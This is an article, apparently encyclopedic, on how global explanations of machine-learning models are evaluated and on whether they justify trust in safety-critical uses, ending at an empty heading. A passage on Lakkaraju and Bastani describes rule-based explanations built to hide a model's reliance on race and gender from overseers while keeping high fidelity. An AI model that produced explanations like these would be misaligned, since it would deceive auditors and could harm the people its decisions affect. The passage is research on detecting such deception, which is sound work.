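# Evaluation criteria for global explanation methods in safety-critical machine learning

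## Global explanations and the origin of the criteria

A global explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model behaves over its whole range of inputs. It can be a set of if-then rules, a ranking of the measurements that the model's outputs depend on most, or a list of human-recognisable properties that the model has learned to detect. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build programs that produce these descriptions because accurate models are often hard to understand. A neural network, for example, is a long chain of arithmetic governed by thousands or billions of numbers, and a doctor or pilot could learn nothing from reading them.

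A wrong explanation is itself dangerous. An engineer who believes that an alarm system responds only to temperature will not think to test what happens when the pressure drops. The explanation therefore needs checking as well as the model. The main criteria are the explanation's accuracy, completeness, and stability when developers retrain the model from a different starting point.

### A trained model and an invented example

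A machine learning model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Its developers describe each input by features, such as age and blood pressure for a patient or temperature and pressure for a boiler. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known answers for a collection of examples. In a neural network, these numbers are the weights on the connections between units. The developers keep some examples out of training as test data, and the model's predictive accuracy is the share of these it gets right.

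Before training begins, the software sets the network's weights to random values, a step called initialisation. A number called the seed determines these values, so repeating a seed gives the same starting weights and changing it gives different ones. Training from different starting weights on identical data can produce networks that score equally well but disagree about particular cases.

Suppose a network controls the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant using temperature, pressure and flow as features. Engineers test it on 100 cases, 20 of them dangerous. It raises 21 alarms, of which 18 are correct and 3 are false, so it misses two dangerous cases. The engineers then run a program that extracts rules from the network. The program returns only one rule: "shut down if temperature is above the limit". This rule reproduces every alarm that came from high temperature and raises no others.

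| Source of the network's alarm | Alarms | Right | False | Alarms the rule also raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 15 | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Low pressure with high flow | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 3 | 15 |

### Kinds of explanation

The temperature rule is a global explanation because it covers every state the plant could be in. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as Tuesday's alarm, which went off because the temperature was nine degrees over the limit. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, write a local explanation as e(f(x)) and a global one as e(f), where f is the model, x an input and e an explanation method. Most of the methods they survey are local. The distinction is not sharp, because a large enough set of local explanations can be combined into a global one.

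Explanations also differ in whether they are added to a finished model or built into it. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model, often by building a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the original. The temperature rule is a surrogate. Other models, such as a short scoring sheet, are readable by construction. Such a model is its own explanation, so it makes little sense to ask whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, give this as one reason for leaving readable models out of their review.

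Global techniques fall roughly into three families. Rule and tree methods restate the model as if-then rules or as a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom is one rule. Feature rankings order the features by how much the model's outputs depend on them, and often come with effect curves, which plot how the output changes as one feature varies. Concept-based methods look inside the network for a property that people recognise, such as "striped" or "fluid in the lung", and estimate how much the outputs depend on it.

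### The criteria of 1995

The criteria come from work on extracting rules from neural networks. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant published a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network to explain the inferences of an expert system. By the mid-1990s there were enough competing methods to need a comparison, which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) provided in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They worried that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explanation. Duch's teaching notes, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, begin from the survey and list six ways in which the methods differ, including the type of rule a method can express, how far it looks inside the network ("translucency"), how much computation it needs and the quality of the extracted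 rules. Quality has four parts: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

Zhou gives the working definitions. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the rules and the network give the same classification. Rules are consistent if extraction after different training sessions leads to the same classifications of the test cases. Comprehensibility, or readability, comes down to counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. For accuracy and fidelity there are formulas:

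fidelity = 1 − Prob{ f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) }

accuracy = 1 − Prob{ f_R(x) ≠ h(x) }

Here x ranges over the test cases, f_R(x) is the rules' answer, f_N(x) is the network's answer and h(x) is the true answer. The formulas differ only in what they compare the rules' answers with. In the plant example, fidelity compares the temperature rule with the network's decisions, and accuracy compares it with the real dangers. "Accuracy" in the 1995 framework therefore means the predictive accuracy of the rules, while "fidelity" means how accurately an explanation describes its model. Nine years later, Zhou still called this the prevailing framework, but objected that it mixes two different aims.

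Consistency is the odd one out, because nobody can assess it from a single network. The plant's engineers would have to train the network again, extract a new set of rules and compare the two sets on the same 100 cases. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, did this with ten networks at a time. They gave each network random initial weights, extracted a decision tree from each, and measured the share of test cases on which all the trees agreed:

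consistency = Prob{ f_1(x) = f_2(x) = … = f_10(x) }

Consistency ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 across four data sets and several training settings. The lowest result came from a data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms, where all ten trees agreed on only about half of the test mushrooms, although their fidelity to their own networks was 1.00 after rounding. Schaaf and colleagues offer two reasons for low consistency. Decision trees are fragile, since a change in one test alters everything below it, and networks with different starting weights end up different. For the mushrooms, the figures suggest that the networks differed, because trees that copy their networks almost perfectly cannot disagree much unless the networks do. Requiring all ten trees to agree is also a strict criterion, and one unusual network could account for the whole shortfall.

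The 1995 consistency criterion is an early but limited form of stability across initialisations. Stability is how similar the explanations are when someone repeats the procedure with a different seed, data sample or network. The 1995 criterion compares only the classifications that follow from the rules, so a rule about temperature and a rule about pressure would count as perfectly consistent if they picked out the same test cases. An engineer who read both rules would get two different ideas of how the plant's network works.

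### Later lists, and one word for several things

The lists have grown since. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a method of explanation, one in three backed it only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it on users. Against this habit they set twelve properties, all beginning with "co". Six concern the content of an explanation:

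- correctness, its faithfulness to the model
- completeness, how much of the model it describes
- consistency, whether identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity, whether similar inputs get similar ones
- contrastivity, whether it can answer "why not?" and "what if?"
- covariate complexity, how complicated its features and their interactions are

Three criteria concern the presentation of the explanation. Compactness is its size, composition is its format, and confidence is whether it includes any measure of certainty. The remaining three concern the user. Context is relevance to the user's needs, coherence is agreement with what the user already believes, and controllability is whether the user can influence the explanation.

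The four criteria of 1995 do not correspond one to one with these twelve. Comprehensibility is split into several properties, including compactness and composition. Fidelity corresponds to both correctness, which is faithfulness to the model, and part of completeness. Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, and output-completeness, which includes how well the explanation agrees with the model's predictions. The rule-extraction literature had always measured fidelity as this agreement.

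Molnar's *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, stays closer to the older vocabulary. Its list, taken from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), keeps accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, along with three properties of the method: expressive power, translucency and algorithmic complexity. It adds stability, certainty and representativeness (how many cases an explanation covers), among others. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, which is specifically about global rule sets, Vilone and Longo (2021) scored five extraction programs on fifteen data sets by eight measures: completeness, correctness, fidelity, robustness to small changes to the input, the number of rules, their average length, the overlap between them, and the fraction of possible answers that at least one rule predicts.

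Much of this vocabulary has different meanings in different papers. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds another sense of "consistency", a logical one.

| Word | What it means | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation agrees with the model | Nauta and colleagues |
| Correctness | The rules agree with the true answers | Vilone and Longo |
| Completeness | The explanation describes much of the model's behaviour | Nauta and colleagues |
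| Completeness | Some rule applies to each input | Vilone and Longo |
| Consistency | Rules from separate training sessions classify alike | Andrews and colleagues |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Nauta and colleagues |
| Consistency | Models that predict alike get similar explanations | Molnar |
| Consistency | At least one network could obey all the rules at once | *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* |
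| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Molnar |

The differences are large enough to change how a method is judged. One of the programs that Vilone and Longo tested extracted rules from a network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules matched the true answers in 81 percent of cases and the network's answers in 98 percent. A paper could report either figure as the rules' "correctness." Completeness can be more misleading. On a data set of printed letters, another program produced rules that covered every input, and so scored perfectly on completeness, but agreed with the network on only 15 percent of inputs.

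The meaning of stability seems to have changed when the criterion was applied to global explanations. Molnar writes about explanations of individual predictions, where the obvious comparison is between one input and its neighbour. A global explanation covers all the inputs together, so it has no neighbour, but it can vary between the runs that produce it. The closest criterion in Molnar's chapter is consistency between models, and Molnar warns that two models can make similar predictions from different features, in which case their explanations ought to differ. Nauta and colleagues include a similar point under consistency, citing the demand that networks trained from different seeds should get the same explanation when they follow the same reasoning. Checking whether they do requires knowing how the networks reason, which the explanation was supposed to show.

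*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) compared eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found that the field still had no agreed terms. It distinguishes properties, such as fidelity, from the metrics used to measure them, such as the share of test cases on which a rule and a network agree. Two metrics for the same property can lead to opposite conclusions. The paper proposes a standard form on which the inventor of a metric declares what it measures and when it fails, but concedes that the form will not settle whether one paper's "faithfulness" is another's "fidelity". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), one of the eleven surveys, sorted the existing metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on when or how to apply them.

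In spring 2025, researchers from XAI and human-computer interaction spent four days on the problem at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports the results. Timo Speith, one of the participants, had reviewed 160 publications and counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations, many of which were synonyms or overlapped. Stumpf argued in a talk that researchers name and measure even technical qualities such as fidelity and consistency in different ways, which makes them hard to apply uniformly.

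The participants did agree that an explanation should pass technical tests of fidelity and stability before anyone runs a user study. They defined fidelity as the degree to which the explanation reflects the model's decision-making process, so matching the model's outputs is not enough. They suggested testing it by altering whatever the explanation identifies as important and checking whether the model's output changes. They accepted that the details would depend on the type of model and explanation.

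They also considered auditing, where someone must determine whether a whole system is safe or fair. They judged global explanations the most helpful kind for this purpose, and counted fidelity, stability and coverage of as many cases as possible among the most important measures. However, their definition of stability compares explanations for similar inputs. An auditor with only one rule for an entire plant has no second explanation to compare it with, and would have to get one by repeating the extraction or retraining the network.

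## Why experts are said to need explanations before they can trust predictions

An auditor is one of many people who have to answer for what a model does. A doctor who sends a patient home on the strength of a risk score is in the same position, and so is a judge who sets bail. Researchers in XAI often write that explanations will help such people to trust their models. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that these researchers seldom spell out how an explanation is supposed to do this. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

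1. An expert who must answer for a decision needs grounds for relying on a prediction.
2. Good test scores are not sufficient grounds when failures are rare, costly or caused by conditions that the tests did not include.
3. An explanation of the model supplies the grounds that the test scores leave out.
4. Some of these grounds have to come from a global explanation, because checking single cases cannot show what the model does elsewhere.

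Almost no one disputes that a doctor needs some reason to trust a model's prediction. People disagree about whether the model's test results could be enough, and whether explanations provide the benefits their proponents claim.

### What test scores can miss

Suppose the chemical plant's network fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. It would still have about a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of handling 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous situations without a mistake. Even a perfect score on that test would leave the engineers unsure whether the network had this fault, and the hypothetical plant had only 20 dangerous cases to test on.

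More test cases help with rare failures, but not if the test data have the same flaw as the training data, as happened in a much-cited medical case. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers from several institutions tested machine learning in the mid-1990s as a way to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, and guessing gives 0.5.

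The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its output. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient. A model trained on these records learns that asthma lowers the risk, so a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit could send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

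Testing the model on held-out records could not have exposed this, because the asthmatics in those records had received the same intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them was therefore accurate, and a corrected model would probably have scored slightly worse.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could have dealt with asthma itself, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients or by deleting the asthma feature, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home as well. Nobody could read the networks to find out, so the project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

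Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model:

g(E[y]) = β_0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here y records whether the patient died, so E[y] is the probability of death, and g is a fixed function that converts this probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. β_0 is a baseline. Each f_j is a graph of how much one feature, x_j, adds to the risk at each of its values, and each f_ij is a heat map that shows the same for a pair of features. The model consisted of 46 graphs and ten heat maps, few enough for a doctor to review them all. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

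Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause, since these patients may get earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana (2017) draws a general rule in *Transparent ML*, a set of slides for a talk. According to the slides, an imaginary model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 is not safe to use, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

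The pneumonia case is good evidence that a model can score well and still be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that black boxes need explaining, because nobody explained the neural networks. People found the danger by reading a different, interpretable model trained on the same kind of data.

### The case for relying on proven results

Some philosophers and ethicists reject the demand for explanations, at least in medicine. They point out that doctors already rely on many treatments that nobody can explain. Aspirin was a standard painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because patients got better. Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing more tissue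 would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

The objection has a more general form in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs. On this view, a doctor may rely on a black box with a proven record, much as people rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. Requiring explanations can also harm patients, because some will get a wrong diagnosis if the readable model is less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that several authors have called the preference for readable systems a possible "lethal prejudice".

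Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable systems. An earlier version of their paper, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, argues that designers have a practical reason to build them, because clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. An accurate system helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. This argument concerns what doctors will accept, not whether they are right to insist on interpretability.

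The pneumonia case suggests a stronger reply. Aspirin and lithium earned their reputations by working on patients, whereas the neural networks had been tested only on stored records of patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. Predicting accurately who dies under the usual care does not prove that the networks could decide who needs that care. The critics can answer that the remedy is a proper trial, and the pneumonia project did plan one. But the researchers feared that during a trial the networks might send some unknown group of patients home, and that they would learn of the problem from the deaths. Researchers need evidence that a system is safe enough before they try it on people, and in this case readable models provided it.

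The objection still has some force, because how well an explanation works as a check depends on how much its reader knows. People noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Where medical knowledge is poor, an expert who edits a model until it looks sensible may be deleting something true, just as the surgeons dismissed the smaller operation because of their theory.

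The loss in accuracy from using a readable model varies. Logistic regression performed far worse than the neural networks on one of the old data sets, but the newer readable model outperformed the random forests on the other. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more generally that high-stakes decisions call for models that are readable from the start.

### When trust is warranted

"Trust" in the argument's conclusion can mean either a person's attitude or a justified attitude. Jacovi and Miller separate the two, defining trust as believing that a model will keep to a certain "contract" and accepting the risk of being wrong. The contract is whatever the person is relying on the model to do, such as diagnose correctly or treat people of different races alike. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

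Trust in a model is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, meaning its actual reliability for the use in question. The test is whether the trust would change if the model's reliability did. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional would trust it just as much if its predictions became much worse but the screens stayed the same. The doctor's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the tool is excellent.

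Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respected studies. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and this reasoning has to match the user's idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be test results, a record in actual use or the opinion of an expert who has examined the model. Extrinsic trust is warranted only if the tests resemble the situations in which the user will rely on the model, and the tests of the pneumonia networks did not.

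Under the definition, behaviour alone can warrant trust, which is a large concession to critics of explanation. The definition also sets a high standard for explanations. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialised medical task and still have no grounds for trusting it, because they do not know what good reasoning about the task looks like.

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, argue that understanding and trust can each occur without the other. Their example of understanding without trust is a model that predicts which credit card customers will fail to pay. A ranking of its features and a study of its errors showed that it gave too much weight to the customer's most recent repayment. It often failed to foresee defaults by customers whose last payment was on time, and payments by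 customers whose last payment was late. Hall and colleagues conclude that the model is explainable but probably not trustworthy. Their example of trust without understanding is fraud detection, where financial companies used neural networks for years before reliable explanation methods were widely available, and trusted them when they performed well.

In Jacovi and Miller's terms, trust in the fraud detectors was extrinsic, and distrust of the credit model was warranted. They count distrust of a bad model among the proper aims of explanation, so the credit example partly supports the argument for explanations. But the ranking alone could not have exposed the fault. Lenders would naturally look at recent repayments, so a banker who saw only the ranking might well have approved. Hall and colleagues also had to find the model's errors, which required knowing which customers had actually paid.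 They recommend explanations for understanding a model, and debugging and tests for discrimination for directly increasing trust in it.

### What single cases leave out

Even if explanations supply grounds for trust, local ones might not be enough. Suppose the plant's engineers pick five of the network's 21 alarms at random and ask for an explanation of each. High temperature caused 15 of the alarms, so there is about a 15 percent chance that all five explanations mention only temperature. The engineers would then not learn that the network also responds to low pressure combined with high flow. They also would not learn about the two dangerous cases in which the network raised no alarm, because they asked only about alarms.

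Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, say that local explanations suit a decision maker who plans to review every decision, while global explanations suit someone who has to approve a model before it starts making decisions without human involvement.

Jacovi and Miller give an example of what a wider view can add. In their example, a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss, but is usually right about some kinds of loan applicant and usually wrong about others. Nobody would trust the model without knowing this pattern. A loan officer who knew it could rely on the model for the first kind and ignore it for the rest, even though its overall score would be the same.

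A global explanation can provide this knowledge only if it describes the model well in the cases that matter. The temperature rule was global but still left out six alarms. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for similar gaps in local and global explanations of models that predicted death in intensive care, income, success in the bar exam or reoffending. They used four real data sets and measured each explanation's fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7 percent, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below the average. In simulations of people making decisions with such explanations, larger gaps in fidelity could lead to less accurate decisions for some groups than for others. A doctor told that an explanation matches its model for 95 percent of patients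 does not know whether the other 5 percent are mostly women.

### Explanations that mislead

A global explanation can also be accurate by the usual measure and still mislead people about the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to build explanations that would persuade people to trust a model they would reject if they could see how it worked.

After an arrest, American judges decide whether a defendant may go free until the trial, and a model can help by predicting who will flee or commit another crime. In one study, 47 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions looked at 37 features in a data set of about 32,000 defendants and marked which ones such a model should and should not use. They most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

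Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two wanted features. It was right about 83 percent of the test defendants. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out what they thought of it. For the other participants, the researchers generated three more sets of rules to explain the model. A program searched for short rules that agreed with the model as often as possible, with extra instructions about which features to include or avoid.

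In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, chosen at random. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
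| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with the two wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Each group had about ten students, so 9.1 percent and 10 percent both represent one person, and the exact figures mean little. The difference between one student in ten and nearly nine in ten is still too large to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

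An explanation can match a model's predictions and still mislead when features are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani show this with a model that has two features, x_1 and x_2, which always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" when x_2 is at least zero. An explanation that uses the rule "yes when x_1 is at least zero" always gives the same answer as the model, so its fidelity is perfect. If the reader would welcome the use of x_1 but forbid the use of x_2, the explanation hides the model's use of the forbidden feature.

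Real features overlap less neatly, and a second result covers this case. Call an explanation acceptable if it includes the wanted features and leaves out the forbidden ones. An acceptable explanation of an unacceptable model will be faithful enough to satisfy its readers whenever

L(E, B) + 2e_R + e_A ≤ e_+

Here L(E, B) is the share of cases in which the best possible explanation, E, disagrees with the black box, B. e_R is the share in which B disagrees with the best acceptable model, and it is small when the permitted features can be used to reconstruct the forbidden ones, as a postcode can reveal race. e_A is the fidelity lost by requiring the explanation of that model to be acceptable too, and e_+ is the most disagreement that readers will tolerate. For example, if each of the three terms on the left is 1 percent, readers who tolerate 4 percent can be deceived.

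The experiment has limits. The participants were students, and no actual defendants depended on their answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani classed the model as untrustworthy because people who saw it rejected it, which is a judgement more about fairness than reliability. The misleading explanations were also deliberate, whereas an ordinary extraction program is not instructed to avoid race, although it may by accident choose a feature that overlaps with race.

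One possible defence is to let people ask questions about the model. In a small follow-up, six of the students could explore different explanations of it, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model.

### Which explanations people trust

The law students' trust depended on the explanation they happened to see. Explanations are useful only if people trust good models more than bad ones. Researchers call this trust calibration. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested it on 196 people recruited online, who imagined running a company and having to choose software for recognising handwritten digits.

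All participants first compared two models on accuracy figures alone. The first model had scored 99 percent on one set of images but only 80 percent on another, which suggested that it had memorised its examples. The second had scored 95 and 90 percent. Participants rightly gave the second model better ratings for trustworthiness and related qualities. On a scale from 1 to 6, where lower numbers mean more trust, it got 2.4 and the first model got 2.9.

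A group of 100 participants then compared two further models using Unsupervised DeepView, a program that maps a whole data set, with each image as a point. Colours show where the model is certain and where it is unsure or easy to fool. Alongside this global view, the display shows a few example images. This time both models had the same accuracy, but the researchers had trained one without a standard technique that helps models cope with new data. That model was uncertain about many more images, and participants trusted it less, with a rating of 3.5 against 2.9.

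This counts as modest calibration. The participants may simply have preferred the map with fewer uncertain points, and a model that is uncertain about hard cases can be safer than one that is certain about everything. The effect was also somewhat smaller than with the plain accuracy figures. When Newen and colleagues compared the 100 participants with the 96 who had seen only figures, they found no significant difference in trust in the explanation or in satisfaction with it. They report that people distrusted the map significantly more than the figures, but the p-value was 0.070, above their own threshold of 0.05. 36 participants named the number of uncertain points on the map as the deciding factor and 29 named the individual images, so the global and local parts of the display were about equally influential.

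Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared global and local explanations more directly. They asked 42people, also recruited online, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation of a model's answer and sometimes without. Two of the four kinds of explanation came from global surrogates, a logistic regression that gave each word a weight and a decision tree. The third, from a program called LIME, listed the words that mattered in the single review. The fourth, from a program called Anchors, was a rule that covered a group of similar reviews.

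When participants chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 out of 39 picked the logistic regression, 9 picked the decision tree, and 3 picked Anchors or LIME. The two global explanations also scored higher on satisfaction, with 3.04 and 2.96 out of 5, against 2.62 for Anchors and 2.55 for LIME. But when Cesarini and colleagues measured usefulness by how quickly people classified the reviews, the Anchors rules were the most helpful.

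The participants' comments suggest why they trusted the global explanations. They liked words that were obviously about films, and a list of the words that matter across thousands of reviews contains more of those. The logistic regression was also a very faithful surrogate, agreeing with the model in at least 99 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 88 percent for the tree. But the participants did not know this, so it cannot explain their trust. They also had nothing at stake. Jacovi and Miller argue that people who run no risk cannot trust or distrust a model, which means that an experiment with film reviews measures something closer to taste.

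*Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, simulated a dangerous situation in a computer game. The 40 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 24, supervised a firefighting robot that made some decisions itself and left the more morally sensitive ones to the human. Half saw how each feature of the situation had contributed to the robot's assessment. The other half saw a general statement about how often the robot's assessment was above or below its threshold in situations of that kind. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot or how often they disagreed with its decisions. With 20 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference.

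None of these participants was a practising expert in the task. For *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in computer security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) interviewed one specialist for each of three tasks. The methods were designed to explain single predictions, so the interviews provide only indirect evidence about global explanations.

One specialist with more than ten years of experience examined an alarm from a network that monitors system logs. Several methods had marked the first event in the log as a very important sign of trouble, but the specialist thought it should not have counted at all. The specialist wanted to know each method's confidence level, because otherwise there was no good way to choose between them.

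Another specialist with similar experience looked at eight lists, produced by explanation methods, of the features that most affected the predictions of a malicious PDF detector. The detector was 99.6 percent accurate, but the lists disagreed widely. The specialist immediately decided to use only the methods that ranked a certain feature of the file's images first.

The decision defeats the purpose of the check, though it is understandable. All eight lists described the same detector. Because the specialist kept the ones that matched an existing belief, the specialist could not find out whether the detector worked as expected, and would have missed a surprise like the asthma rule. Experts can reject an explanation because the model is wrong, because the explanation is wrong or because they are wrong themselves, and they cannot tell which from a list of features.

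### More trust and better decisions

The argument depends on explanations improving what experts do, but these experiments mostly measured how people felt. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked whether the students would deploy a model, Newen and colleagues collected ratings, and Cesarini and colleagues timed their participants. None of them reported whether people made more correct decisions with a global explanation than without one.

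Higher trust is no substitute for that measurement. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate. They also cite an experiment in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite knowing some of the mathematics behind the models. Balagopalan and colleagues mention research in which people who saw explanations of a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. In another study they mention, the explanations people found most useful were also the ones they mistakenly trusted.

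Jacovi and Miller propose a way to tell warranted from unwarranted trust. An experimenter measures how much people trust a model, changes the model's quality, for instance by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measures their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. An experimenter could run this test on doctors with two pneumonia models, one that treats asthma as protective and one that does not. If the explanations work, the doctors should trust the faulty model less and admit asthmatic patients even when it recommends sending them home.

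Lakkaraju and Bastani kept a model the same and changed only its explanation, and the share of students who trusted the model rose from 10 to 88 percent. The increase was unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's definition, because the model had not improved.

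## What safety assurance and regulation ask of an explanation

To get an aircraft or a medical device approved, the people who build it must give others good, documented reasons to believe that it is safe for its intended use. An expert's trust is not enough, even when it is warranted. Engineers call the work of providing these reasons safety assurance, and in many industries it ends with a document called a safety case.

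### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until specific evidence, such as a test result, can support each of them, and it explains why the narrower claims together establish the broad one. For the chemical plant, the broad claim might be that the network shuts the plant down whenever conditions become dangerous, and a narrower claim might be that it responds to low pressure combined with high flow. An extracted rule about this combination could be evidence for the narrower claim, but the temperature rule could not, because it does not include pressure.

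*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) contains part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient remains exposed to complications such as pneumonia. The broad claim was that the network met its safety requirement of making "timely" predictions. The researchers did not specify how early or late a prediction could be and still count as timely.

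Four of the narrower claims rested on this evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network was a reasonable choice of model | AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression | Test score |
| The training suited the safety requirement | The training cases that most influenced one prediction | Local explanation |
| The predictions depend on medically relevant factors | A feature ranking averaged over all the data | Global explanation |
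| Small changes to the input do not easily reverse a prediction | The changes needed to reverse it for one patient | Local explanation |

The ranking came from DeepLIFT, which scores each feature by comparing the network's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by the oxygen content of the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ordering, so Jia and colleagues counted it as evidence that the network had learned valid medical associations.

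Agreement with what doctors already believe is a limited test of an explanation. The security specialist who kept only the rankings that looked right relied on a similarly limited test. Averaging DeepLIFT scores can also hide a feature's influence. The scores can be positive or negative, so a feature that raises the prediction for half the patients and lowers it for the other half could have an average score near zero.

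The local evidence covered very few patients. To decide whether to train the network on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, the researchers picked one test patient for whom including this group had led to a wrong prediction. Three of the 15 training cases most harmful to that prediction came from the group, and the researchers then left the whole group out. For the last claim in the table, they found that at least five features had to change to reverse one patient's prediction. They accepted that a single patient could not show that the network was robust, and marked the claim as unfinished.

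Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. A network like theirs would often need clinical trials too.

A ranking can still reveal differences that test scores miss. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compared two kinds of network on the same ventilator task. The first was right in 86.5 percent of cases and the second in 87.1 percent, so a regulator would have had little reason to prefer either on accuracy alone. According to DeepLIFT, however, the second gave noticeably more weight to age and gender, while the first relied more on factors clinicians normally consider. McDermid and colleagues think the ranking would help a regulator ask the right questions, but they warn against concluding that the first network was less biased, since a model that ignores gender can still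 treat men and women unfairly.

### Who needs a global explanation

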